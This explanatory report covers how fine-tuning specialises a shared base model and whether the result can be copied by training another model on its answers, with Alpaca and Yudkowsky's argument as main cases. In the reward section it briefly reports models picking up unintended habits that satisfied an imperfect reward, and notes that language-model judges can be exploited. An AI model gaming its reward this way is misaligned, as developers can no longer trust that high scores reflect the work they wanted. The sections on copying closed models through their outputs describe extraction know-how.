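# Fine-tuning a shared base model toward different goals, and copying a specialised model by questioning it

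## Base models, fine-tuning and the argument that exposed answers can be copied

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible *token* (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers usually make such models in two stages. They first train a general model, called a *base model*, on a very large collection of text. They then train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, ratings or graded tasks, which is called *fine-tuning* or, in many sources, post-training. One company can fine-tune a base model into a contract reviewer, while another turns the same model, or a very similar one, into a programming assistant.

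Developers put much of their private material into fine-tuning, so it matters commercially whether an outsider can copy the result. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent under $600 to buy answers from one of OpenAI's models and fine-tune a base model from Meta on them. The resulting model behaved much like OpenAI's. A day later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, argued that any company that gives customers wide access to its model is giving away its fine-tuning.

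### What a base model is made of

A model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the strengths of the connections inside its network. A large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as repeated correction, in which the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment from where the first stage of training stopped. A fine-tuned model therefore has its own weights, which a glossary from the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists separately from the pre-trained ones. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and train it further. Some developers publish their models' weights, and such models are called *open-weight*. By late 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed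 models in capability, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

The first stage is expensive, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (GPUs or similar). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and the computing used to train frontier language models is rising fivefold.

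The text is much easier to get than the chips. The non-profit Common Crawl maintains a collection of more than 300 billion web pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls this collection a foundation for training most language models and estimates that it holds over 100 trillion tokens. The collection excludes pages behind a login, including much of social media.

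Meta's LLaMA, the base model in the Stanford experiment, shows how far a developer can get with such material. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, used only publicly available data. Common Crawl supplied 67 per cent of it and C4, a cleaned-up set of web text, another 15 per cent. The rest came from computer code on GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Cleaning the data took some skill. The team removed duplicate lines, filtered out low-quality pages and trained a small classifier to keep pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites as references. They also noted that most other developers relied partly on data that was not public or not documented, so "widely available" describes most of a base model's text but perhaps not all of it. Training the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens took 2,048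 GPUs about 21 days.

### What fine-tuning changes

A base model continues text, which is different from doing what the user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, a reasonable guess at what might come next on a web page. InstructGPT, the same model after fine-tuning, began to tell the story. The team chose the prompt to illustrate this difference but did not select the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 can manage such tasks if the user words the request carefully enough.

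To fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote example answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to another 33,000. OpenAI trained GPT-3 first on the example answers and then to produce the kind of answer the contractors had ranked highly.

Developers can fine-tune one base model toward several different goals. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full record of one such family of models, made mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. The family starts from one base model design and includes a "Think" version that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, an "Instruct" version that answers briefly and can call other software, and a set of research variants for mathematics, code and other tasks. A *specialised model* is a base model that has been fine-tuned toward one goal, and its *specialisation* is the difference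 between its behaviour and the base model's.

Developers who publish their figures use most of their computing to train the base model. The table below draws on the two projects just described and adds figures from *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a more recent model, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which lists the amounts of training text for several open models.

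| Model | Measure | Base model | Fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175 billion weights) | Petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 4.9 for demonstrations, 60 for the version trained on rankings | Ouyang and colleagues |
| EngGPT2 | GPU-hours | about 235,000 | about 4,000 | *EngGPT2* |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion weights) | Tokens of text | 5.93 trillion | 45 billion | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
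| Olmo 3 Think (32 billion weights) | Days elapsed | about 47 | about 9 | Ettinger and colleagues |

A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. On the first three measures, fine-tuning comes to 2 per cent of the base or less. The Olmo days look different because they count elapsed time, including repeated runs to find good settings, long rounds of testing and some machine trouble. Ettinger and colleagues warn that the usual accounting leaves out these real costs. It is also unclear how well the ratios apply to today's leading companies, which disclose little about how they train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that recent gains have come increasingly from fine-tuning and from extra computing at the time of use, so fine-tuning's share may well be higher at those companies.

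The main expense of fine-tuning is labour. The same assessment describes this stage as only moderately demanding in computing but highly demanding in labour. People have to write the examples and judge the answers, and for a specialised field they may have to be experts.

### What a paying customer sees

Most of the best-known commercial developers keep their weights private and sell answers, so customers never receive a copy of the model. A customer can type into a chat window or connect their own program through an *application programming interface* (API), which takes in text and returns text for a fee.

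Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list what a closed system may contain besides the language model: hidden instructions that the provider places before the user's question, filters on the output, web search, and sometimes more than one model. Providers generally do not state how the system picks each token from the probabilities. They can also change the system without changing its name. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for OpenAI's models changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Michaelov and colleagues are worried about scientists who want to draw conclusions from such systems, but the point applies equally to a competitor who trains on the answers, because the competitor is copying the behaviour of the whole system as it was when they questioned it.

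An outsider could learn much more from the model's probabilities than from the words in its output, because they show how likely each alternative was. Some APIs return some of these probabilities, but none returns all of them. Asking the model to state them is a poor substitute, because a model has no direct access to its probabilities and the numbers it writes may not match them.

Many recent models also write a *reasoning trace*, a text in which they work toward the answer. Customers often see little of it. According to Anthropic's technical documentation for its Claude models, developers never receive the raw trace. The API returns either a summary or an empty field, depending on a setting, and charges the same for both. According to an Anthropic help page, the customer does receive the trace in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with each new turn of the conversation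 so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

### Alpaca

In early 2023, OpenAI's customers could question its models but not inspect them, which frustrated academic researchers who wanted to study models that follow instructions. No freely accessible one came close to text-davinci-003, a commercial model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on its own private data. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) set out to make a substitute at Stanford on an academic budget.

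The Stanford group needed a good base model and a good set of instructions with answers. Meta had just released LLaMA, and the group used the smallest version, which has 7 billion weights. For the instructions, they started from 175 examples that people had written and had text-davinci-003 generate similar ones, together with the answers. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight GPUs, which would cost less than $100 at most cloud providers.

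Stanford's fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours. Scaling down the figures for the largest LLaMA by number of weights and amount of text suggests that Meta had used about 75,000 GPU-hours to train the base model. The estimate is rough, but it shows that nearly all the computation behind Alpaca was done before Stanford began.

text-davinci-003 was the *teacher*, the model being questioned, and LLaMA 7B was the *student*, the model that learns from the answers. Training a student only on a teacher's text is called *imitation*. The Stanford group had none of OpenAI's weights, probabilities, demonstrations or rankings.

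The five student authors then compared the two models on a range of everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had produced which answer. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times, and said that the result surprised them. With only 179 verdicts, the result is compatible with a true preference for Alpaca of anywhere from about 43 to 58 per cent, and that range doesn't account for any bias among the judges, who had built Alpaca themselves. The test also covered only single requests, not longer conversations, and a judge can't learn much from two well-written emails about which model has more factual knowledge.

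Alpaca did visibly worse on knowledge. Taori and colleagues report that it often invented facts, "even compared to text-davinci-003", and give the example of an answer naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, when the capital is Dodoma. It would also write fluent misinformation on request. Alpaca had most plainly picked up text-davinci-003's manner. For instance, its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were.

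The group released the examples and training code and put up a public demonstration, which they later withdrew because of hosting costs and weak content filters. They barred commercial use because Meta's licence for LLaMA did not allow it, OpenAI's terms forbade customers to develop competing models from its output, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. Neither legal obstacle made the procedure harder to repeat. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, a news report from that month, pointed out that the larger LLaMA models had already leaked and that others might be trying the same thing with answers from GPT-4.

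### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2023) responded in a Twitter thread on 14 March. He used a joke then current among AI researchers, in which the base model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and fine-tuning is the friendly mask it wears. He argues that companies put great effort into fine-tuning, but if they let people question the resulting model, anyone with their own base model can tell it to "look like that one". He compares this to a factory that rivals can copy after only a glimpse of what goes in and what comes out.

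Without the monsters, the argument has four premises (the numbering is not his):

1. Several developers can obtain a comparable base model. Training one is hugely expensive but straightforward, because it rests on common data such as Common Crawl, and Meta had just released one.
2. Specialisation rests on private data that is costly to produce. The computing is cheap, and companies were counting on the data as part of what protected them from competitors.
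3. A model's answers carry its specialisation. An outsider who has enough of the questions and answers does not need the data behind them.
4. A developer with a comparable base model can collect those answers and train on them for far less than the specialisation originally cost.

Yudkowsky concludes that fine-tuning cannot stay exclusive once the answers are exposed. To make profits, an AI company will need to have an advantage other than its model's capabilities, keep the model's inputs and outputs away from customers, or sue imitators and win.

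His wording is more careful than his tone. He writes of "sufficiently wide-ranging access", so a model that answers only a narrow range of questions might avoid being copied, and he says that competitors can "nearly-clone" a model, so the copy may be somewhat worse. The step from copying to profits also assumes that customers will accept a near-copy in place of the original, which is not among the four premises. But on his account the imitator need not be a customer, since a large enough collection of other people's questions and answers would do.

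The legal exception is the least secure of the three by his own account. He noted that no court had yet tested a ban on commercial imitations, and predicted that if a company enforced one, the copies would appear on file-sharing networks for free. The company would then have to compete with free copies even though its rivals could not sell theirs.

One reader asked whether the argument made it uneconomical to invest in the biggest and costliest models, with most of the benefit going to users. Yudkowsky called that the obvious implication and added that he would not have shared a thought about AI business models that pointed the other way. He therefore selected the argument partly for its likely effect, though this has no bearing on whether its premises are true.

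Others objected that there was nothing new here. Researchers had long known about *knowledge distillation*, in which a large model trains a smaller one. He had two answers. The first concerns the method. Distillation in the textbook sense uses the teacher's full probabilities over every possible next token, and Alpaca had only the text. (Usage has since loosened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies "distillation" to any training of a student on a teacher's outputs, which makes imitation one kind of it.)

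His second answer, which matters more for the argument, is that fine-tuning is much easier to copy than a whole base model, provided the imitator already has a comparable base. Someone who wanted to rebuild everything text-davinci-003 could do from its answers alone would have to extract, question by question, what it had learned in the first stage of training. The Stanford group could skip that work because LLaMA had already been trained on a trillion tokens. They needed the 52,000 examples only to teach it to follow instructions.

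## How private data, curated examples and ratings steer one base model toward different goals

Alpaca's makers fine-tuned LLaMA on only a set of example answers. A company that builds a product for lawyers or programmers usually has its own documents, examples that specialists have written or chosen, and people's judgements about which of two answers is better. All of these can be used to train the same base model, but they change its weights through different calculations and with different effects.

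### One base, two products

In late summer 2026, two companies turned the open-weight model Kimi K3 into products for different professions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Kimi, Moonshot's website for its models, the legal software company Harvey introduced Harvey Tenet, a version for long pieces of legal work, on 20 August. Three weeks later Cognition, which makes the programming assistant Devin, released SWE-2, a coding model.

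Both companies report that they improved on K3 in their own field. In Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, Tenet completes almost twice as many unseen tasks as K3 on a benchmark of legal work. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a rise from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent on a benchmark of coding work. Each company designed the benchmark it used, so the exact sizes of the gains deserve some caution.

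K3 was a base model only in a loose sense. Cognition notes that Moonshot had already trained it extensively on coding tasks. Harvey therefore started with a model already partly specialised in programming and trained it for legal work.

### Private documents

The most direct way to use a private archive is to continue the first stage of training on it. The *loss*, which is the quantity that training makes smaller, adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

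L = −Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one assigned 0.9 adds only 0.1. Training on an archive of ten thousand unlabelled leases from one law firm makes the firm's standard clauses more probable, along with their order, their numbering and the names of recurring landlords.

Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool, began this way when it built Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the company's research team, describes how they further trained Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion weights, on a large dataset made up mostly of code. The loss on Cursor's own codebase fell steadily during this training. To test whether a model that predicts code better also writes better code, the team gave a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family three different amounts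 of this training, then put all three versions through the same later stages. The versions with lower loss scored higher on coding tasks. This was only three runs on one small model, but it suggests that training on more code helps a model write code as well as predict it.

A company can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use *retrieval*, in which software looks up relevant documents and places them before each question. Retrieval works well when a passage contains the answer, but less well when the model has to understand a whole system. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, gives the example of C3 AI, a business software company whose internal type system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11 per cent of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate of leading models to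 around 60 per cent, but each response then took roughly two minutes.

Harvey and a partner called Engram tried storing a law firm's knowledge partly in a model's weights and partly in text notes that the model consults. They trained a small Qwen model on the client files of an imaginary firm, about 100 million tokens in all. The model explored the files, wrote a million tokens of structured notes, and then went through further training that moved much of the content into its weights. Harvey reports that this raised the share of grading criteria the model met by more than 15 per cent and cut the tokens it used on completed tasks by 58 per cent, since it no longer had to re-read the same files for every question.

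### Curated examples

Documents rarely show how to answer a question. A model that has absorbed a firm's correspondence might continue a client's email with another client's email. *Supervised fine-tuning* corrects this with pairs, each consisting of a prompt x and an answer y that somebody considers good. The loss has the same form as before, but only the tokens of the answer count:

L(x, y) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

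Here yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and the developer averages the loss over all the pairs.

This calculation pushes the model toward the whole answer, word by word. It cannot separate the features that made a lawyer choose the answer from incidental ones, so the model learns tone, length and mistakes as readily as substance. Alpaca's short answers are an example.

Curated examples are sometimes used to teach a model a manner of replying. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a language model whose base was trained only on English text from before 1931. According to their account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), they made it converse by fine-tuning the base on pairs of instructions and responses extracted from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. The base already had the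 vocabulary and facts of the period, but it needed the pairs to learn what a reply looks like.

Examples can also teach a model a way of working. Harvey wanted a model that could review the documents in a company merger, which can run to 80 million tokens for a single task, by delegating some of them to subordinate copies of itself. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, delegated too little. Harvey selected the transcripts in which GLM-5.2 had covered the documents most thoroughly and fine-tuned it on them, so no lawyer had to write an example answer of several hundred pages. The share of criteria the model met rose from 46.1 to 60.1 per cent, and Harvey attributes most of the gain to better delegation.

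### Ratings and reward models

A lawyer can judge which of two memos is better in much less time than it takes to write a good one. Rating answers therefore takes less of an expert's time than writing examples, and it also lets people pick out good answers they could not have written themselves.

Developers usually turn such choices into numbers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out the version in common use. Every answer y has a score r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is

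P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If one scores 2 points higher, the rater has an 88 per cent chance of choosing it. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

A *reward model* is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. The developer fits it to the raters' choices by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all the pairs. It can then score answers that no person has seen, so tens of thousands of ratings can guide training on far more answers.

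The developer next trains the language model to earn high scores. If that were the only aim, the model would end up giving whichever answer scored highest, including answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the base:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_base)

E[r(y)] is the average score of the new model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_new(y) · log[p_new(y) / p_base(y)], which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) explains the penalty in the same way, as a guard against straying too far from the starting point. (That starting point is often a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, but the mathematics is the same.)

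The objective has an exact solution. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, reaches it by rewriting the objective as a distance. Put both terms into a single sum:

−β · Σ p_new(y) · log[p_new(y) / (p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The product in the inner brackets is nearly a set of probabilities, except that its values don't add up to 1. Let Z be their total, and let p*(y) be the product divided by Z. The objective then becomes

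β · log Z − β · KL(p_new ‖ p*)

Z depends on the base model and the scores but not on the new model, so training can improve only the second term. The best possible value of that term is zero, which the new model reaches when it equals p*. Hence

p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Fine-tuning multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with that answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

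Suppose a base model can answer some question in three ways. A is a careful answer with citations, B is a short and friendly one, and C is a vague one. A law firm's raters give A a score of 2 and the others 0. The raters at a consumer help line give B a score of 1.5 and the others 0. With β = 1, the two companies end up with quite different models:

| Answer | Base model | Law firm: base × exp(r) | Law firm's model | Help line: base × exp(r) | Help line's model |
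|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.24 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The base model's preferences still affect the fine-tuned models. In the law firm's model, B and C keep their old ratio of 5 to 3 because the raters did not distinguish between them. The help line's model gives its preferred answer, B, 82 per cent of the time with a smaller score than the law firm used, because the base already favoured B. The choice of β matters about as much as the ratings. If the law firm halved β to 0.5, the probability of A would rise to 93 per cent, while at β = 4 it would be only 29 per cent.

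If the base model never gives an answer, that answer's probability stays at zero after training on ratings, however highly raters would have scored it. An answer it gives once in a million times would have to score about 14 points higher than the others, at β = 1, to become as likely as all of them together. Ratings are therefore good for selecting among things the base model can already do, but a firm whose practice is entirely absent from the base model would do better to start with documents or examples.

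Nobody can list every possible answer to a real question, so developers approximate the solution by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the weights a little at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a shortcut that trains the language model directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model. It works because the solution ties each answer's score to the change in its probability (which may also allow an outsider to estimate the scores from the answers). The developer can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with the two models' probabilities, and Z cancels because the formula depends only on differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that this shortcut works only with preferences between answers. Other methods can use any reward, including a grade from a computer program.

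### Tasks with a checker or a rubric

Harvey, Cursor and Cognition all specialise their models largely by grading completed tasks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the American security think tank CNAS, describes the simplest form of this, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts hard problems, often with tools such as web search, and receives a reward when it solves them. Programming suits this method well because a developer can run the code to see whether it works. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes the successor to SWE-2 as the product of reinforcement learning alone, again applied to Kimi K3.

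A legal memo has no such test, so Harvey uses a *rubric*, a list of points that good work must contain. Each of its roughly 1,750 training tasks comes with a short request like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer, a folder of client files, and a rubric with about 50 criteria on average. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about a fact, a conclusion, a citation or formatting. The model searches the files, reads, drafts, and saves its work, sometimes over more than a thousand steps. Another language model, Kimi 2.6, judges the result against the rubric. The reward combines the fraction of criteria met with a count of the underlying legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for a perfect score.

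The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares them with one another. If there were only four attempts, with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average would be 0.5, so training would make the first attempt more likely and the last less likely, and leave the middle two alone. Harvey also divides by the spread of the rewards within the group, so that easy and hard tasks carry similar weight. But rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 then produce the same adjustments as the first set, even though the differences may just be noise in the judging. Harvey therefore judges nearly tied groups again. Cursor's team leaves out the division because they found that it magnifies trivial differences between equally correct attempts.

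*CS224R Final Writeup* (2026), a Stanford student project on the same kind of legal task, notes that rewards from a language-model judge can be noisy and that models can learn to exploit them. How the grader adds up the points also matters a great deal. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a coding benchmark for which experienced maintainers of open-source software write the criteria. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores zero however well it does on the rest. Harvey's reward allows partial credit, which gives the model more feedback on a flawed attempt but also rewards a memo that misses the decisive issue.

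The grade can include the developer's preferences about manner and expense. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and a penalty for effort that grows quickly at first and then more slowly:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, while k and q set the shape of the curve. For example, with k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort lower the score by 2 points, but three more units after the ninety-ninth lower it by only 0.3. This encourages the model to finish small requests quickly and keep working on large ones. A user waiting for a one-line correction will notice a delay that would hardly matter in an hour-long task.

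Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. The formula for p_new suggests the second view. Cursor's team tested this by giving the model several attempts at each task and recording both the average result and the best one. If training only made the model more reliable at solutions it could already find, the average should rise and the best should stay flat. Both rose throughout training, so in this case the model seems to have started finding some solutions that it had hardly ever found before. This is consistent with the formula, under which a rare solution can become common if the reward is large enough. Cursor's model had also been trained further on code before the reinforcement learning began.

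### Low-rank adapters

Training all the weights of a very large model takes a great deal of memory. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a cheaper alternative that works with any of the losses and rewards above. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

W_new = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 64, B has 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the numbers in A and B, which total about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many as in W. The rank limits how complicated the change can be. A developer can store A and B separately as an *adapter* and attach different adapters to the same base, so the law firm and the help line in the example could share one copy of the original weights.

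Harvey trained Tenet with a rank-64 adapter across the whole of K3, while Cursor changed all the weights of K2.5. The choice seems to depend on how much the developer wants to change the model. Freezing W does not protect the model's old abilities, since the adapter alters the result of every calculation that passes through it. According to Lorica, the information company Thomson Reuters began with fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning and found that its models improved at the target tasks but got worse at other things. It then took a strong open-weight model, continued the first stage of its training on company data and fine-tuned the result in several stages. Fortune (2026) reports that the product, Thomson-1, is based on Alibaba's Qwen and will take over document reviews that the company previously gave to Anthropic's Claude.

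### What the expert data costs

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT dealt mostly with everyday requests, but Harvey needed lawyers. It worked with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, to build sets of expert examples and to check and repair tasks that language models had generated. CNAS names Scale AI and Mechanize as other American suppliers in this business, which now covers training environments as well as ratings. These suppliers see much of their customers' private material, so it can leak through them.

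Prices are hard to find, and Harvey gives none. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or roughly $550 million a year, across all its customers. As a crude estimate for a single specialisation, if lawyers at $100 an hour spent ten hours on each of 1,750 tasks, the bill would be $1.75 million before the supplier's margin. The hourly rate and the time per task are invented, and Harvey also used synthetic and public material, but the cost is plainly far higher than what Stanford paid for Alpaca's examples.

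This supports half of Yudkowsky's second premise, that the private data behind a specialisation is expensive. The other half, that the computing is cheap, looks weaker than it did in 2023. Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs over two months. If they ran continuously, that is about 216,000 GPU-hours, roughly 9,000 times as many as Alpaca took, and on faster chips. Most of that computing went into having the model attempt long tasks repeatedly, which is hardly needed when a developer trains on ready-made answers.

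China has fewer suppliers of expert data, which CNAS also takes as a sign that Chinese developers get this data by questioning American models. The suspicion is reasonable, but having fewer suppliers is weak evidence for it, since a developer can also hire its own experts or generate tasks with its own models.

### When the reward differs from the goal

Training can give a model habits its developer didn't intend, because it responds only to the score. Cursor wanted a good programming assistant and rewarded working code, among other things. During training, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. At another point, it started using the command line for everything instead of its other tools. Neither habit lowered the model's reward enough to disappear on its own, so the team added rewards to deal with such behaviour.

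The reward in that case did not account for a flaw, whereas the rater used to train talkie seems to have preferred one. After fine-tuning talkie, their pre-1931 model, on old manuals, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford wanted it to follow instructions better, so they had it answer a range of new prompts and used a current AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge which answers were better. Willison quotes them as saying that a smaller version of talkie came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on popular websites. The team blamed such anachronisms on the feedback from a modern AI.

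The formula shows how this can happen even with a base that has read nothing written after 1930. If the judge gives a numbered list 3 points more than a paragraph with the same content, then at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of a list by about 20. A mild preference is enough if it turns up in thousands of comparisons. Human raters who prefer confident or flattering answers would likewise push the model toward those answers. A competitor who trained on the resulting model's answers would copy the lists too, because the answers reflect what the judge rewarded rather than what the developers wanted. Levine and his colleagues would like to use their own vintage models as judges in future, so that the preferences talkie learns at least come from the right period.

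## How much fine-tuning adds to a shared base

The number of answers an imitator needs depends on how much fine-tuning added to the base. If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to present what it already knows, a modest number of answers might be enough. If it adds thousands of private facts, the imitator has to get those facts from the teacher, which could take a great many questions.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

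Two months after Alpaca appeared, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) suggested that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in the first stage of training, and that fine-tuning only teaches it what form its answers to users should take. If this *superficial alignment hypothesis* is right, fine-tuning should need only a small set of examples.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the others in a consistent, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial models on 300 new requests. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65 per cent of comparisons with text-davinci-003 and 43 per cent of those with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than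 a version of Alpaca fine-tuned from the same base on 52 times as many examples. In smaller experiments, more varied questions and better answers improved the model, but adding more examples of the same kind did little.

This is good evidence that a capable base model needs few examples to become a presentable assistant. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because people asked for things like recipes and parenting advice, which the base model's training data covered at length, and nothing in the test depended on a company's private material. The hypothesis was also hard to test as stated, because nobody had said how to measure knowledge or distinguish it from form.

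### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces these vague terms with a length in bits. The *complexity* of a task at a given score is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. If the program may also use a model's weights, which don't count toward its length, the definition becomes

C(task, score | model) = the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help

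If the hypothesis is correct, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

A set of a teacher's answers, packaged with code that trains the base on them, is also a program of this kind. To reach the score, an imitator with the same base therefore needs at least as much information as the shortest such program contains.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or the weights of a small adapter. The researchers tested three open models, SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, on school mathematics problems, English-to-French translation, and following precise instructions.

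The models solved between 3 and 30 per cent of the mathematics problems after the first stage of training alone. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the larger Olmo's score to 72.2 per cent. Raising it to 78.4 per cent took 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as much. If a commercial specialisation behaves similarly, the last few points of quality, which may be the ones customers pay for, could account for most of the information an imitator has to copy.

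Reaching the best score the researchers could get from a base model took even longer programs. The smaller Olmo needed about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for instructions. SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes for mathematics, about enough to replace all 3 billion of its weights, so there may well be a much shorter program that nobody has found. After the developers' own fine-tuning, less than a kilobyte was usually enough for strong performance, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly helped. Part of this drop may have occurred because the developers had included training data for both tasks in their fine-tuning.

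These tasks are all public, and the web is full of French and school mathematics. Fine-tuning on private knowledge can be quite different. Suppose a law firm wants its model to recall the outcomes of 100,000 confidential cases, each of which had 16 equally likely possible outcomes. Recording each outcome takes 4 bits, so the program needs at least 50 kilobytes for the outcomes alone, however good the base model is.

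A short program can also take a lot of work to find. The researchers counted only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A six-digit safe combination takes 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try hundreds of thousands of combinations. Similarly, a specialisation of a few kilobytes could have cost millions of dollars in lawyers' time.

The training method also affects how much a model has to absorb. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Its score on the same school mathematics test rose from 76 to 91 per cent. On average over six mathematics benchmarks, adjusting the 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training every weight. This was a favourable case, because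 the model had already been through instruction tuning and may have seen similar problems in its first stage of training.

Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 per cent with so few numbers. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on examples also has to absorb their incidental details, whereas a reward only indicates whether an attempt succeeded. An imitator who trains on answers faces the same difficulty, so copying a specialisation may take more information than creating it did. The researchers caution, though, that training on a model's own outputs might work differently from training on the solutions they used.

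### Whether fine-tuning adds abilities and facts

If specialisation gave a model abilities it never had, the superficial alignment hypothesis would be wrong about that specialisation. Cursor's team tested for this by comparing its model's average and best attempts. Other researchers test whether the base model catches up when given enough attempts. They use *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

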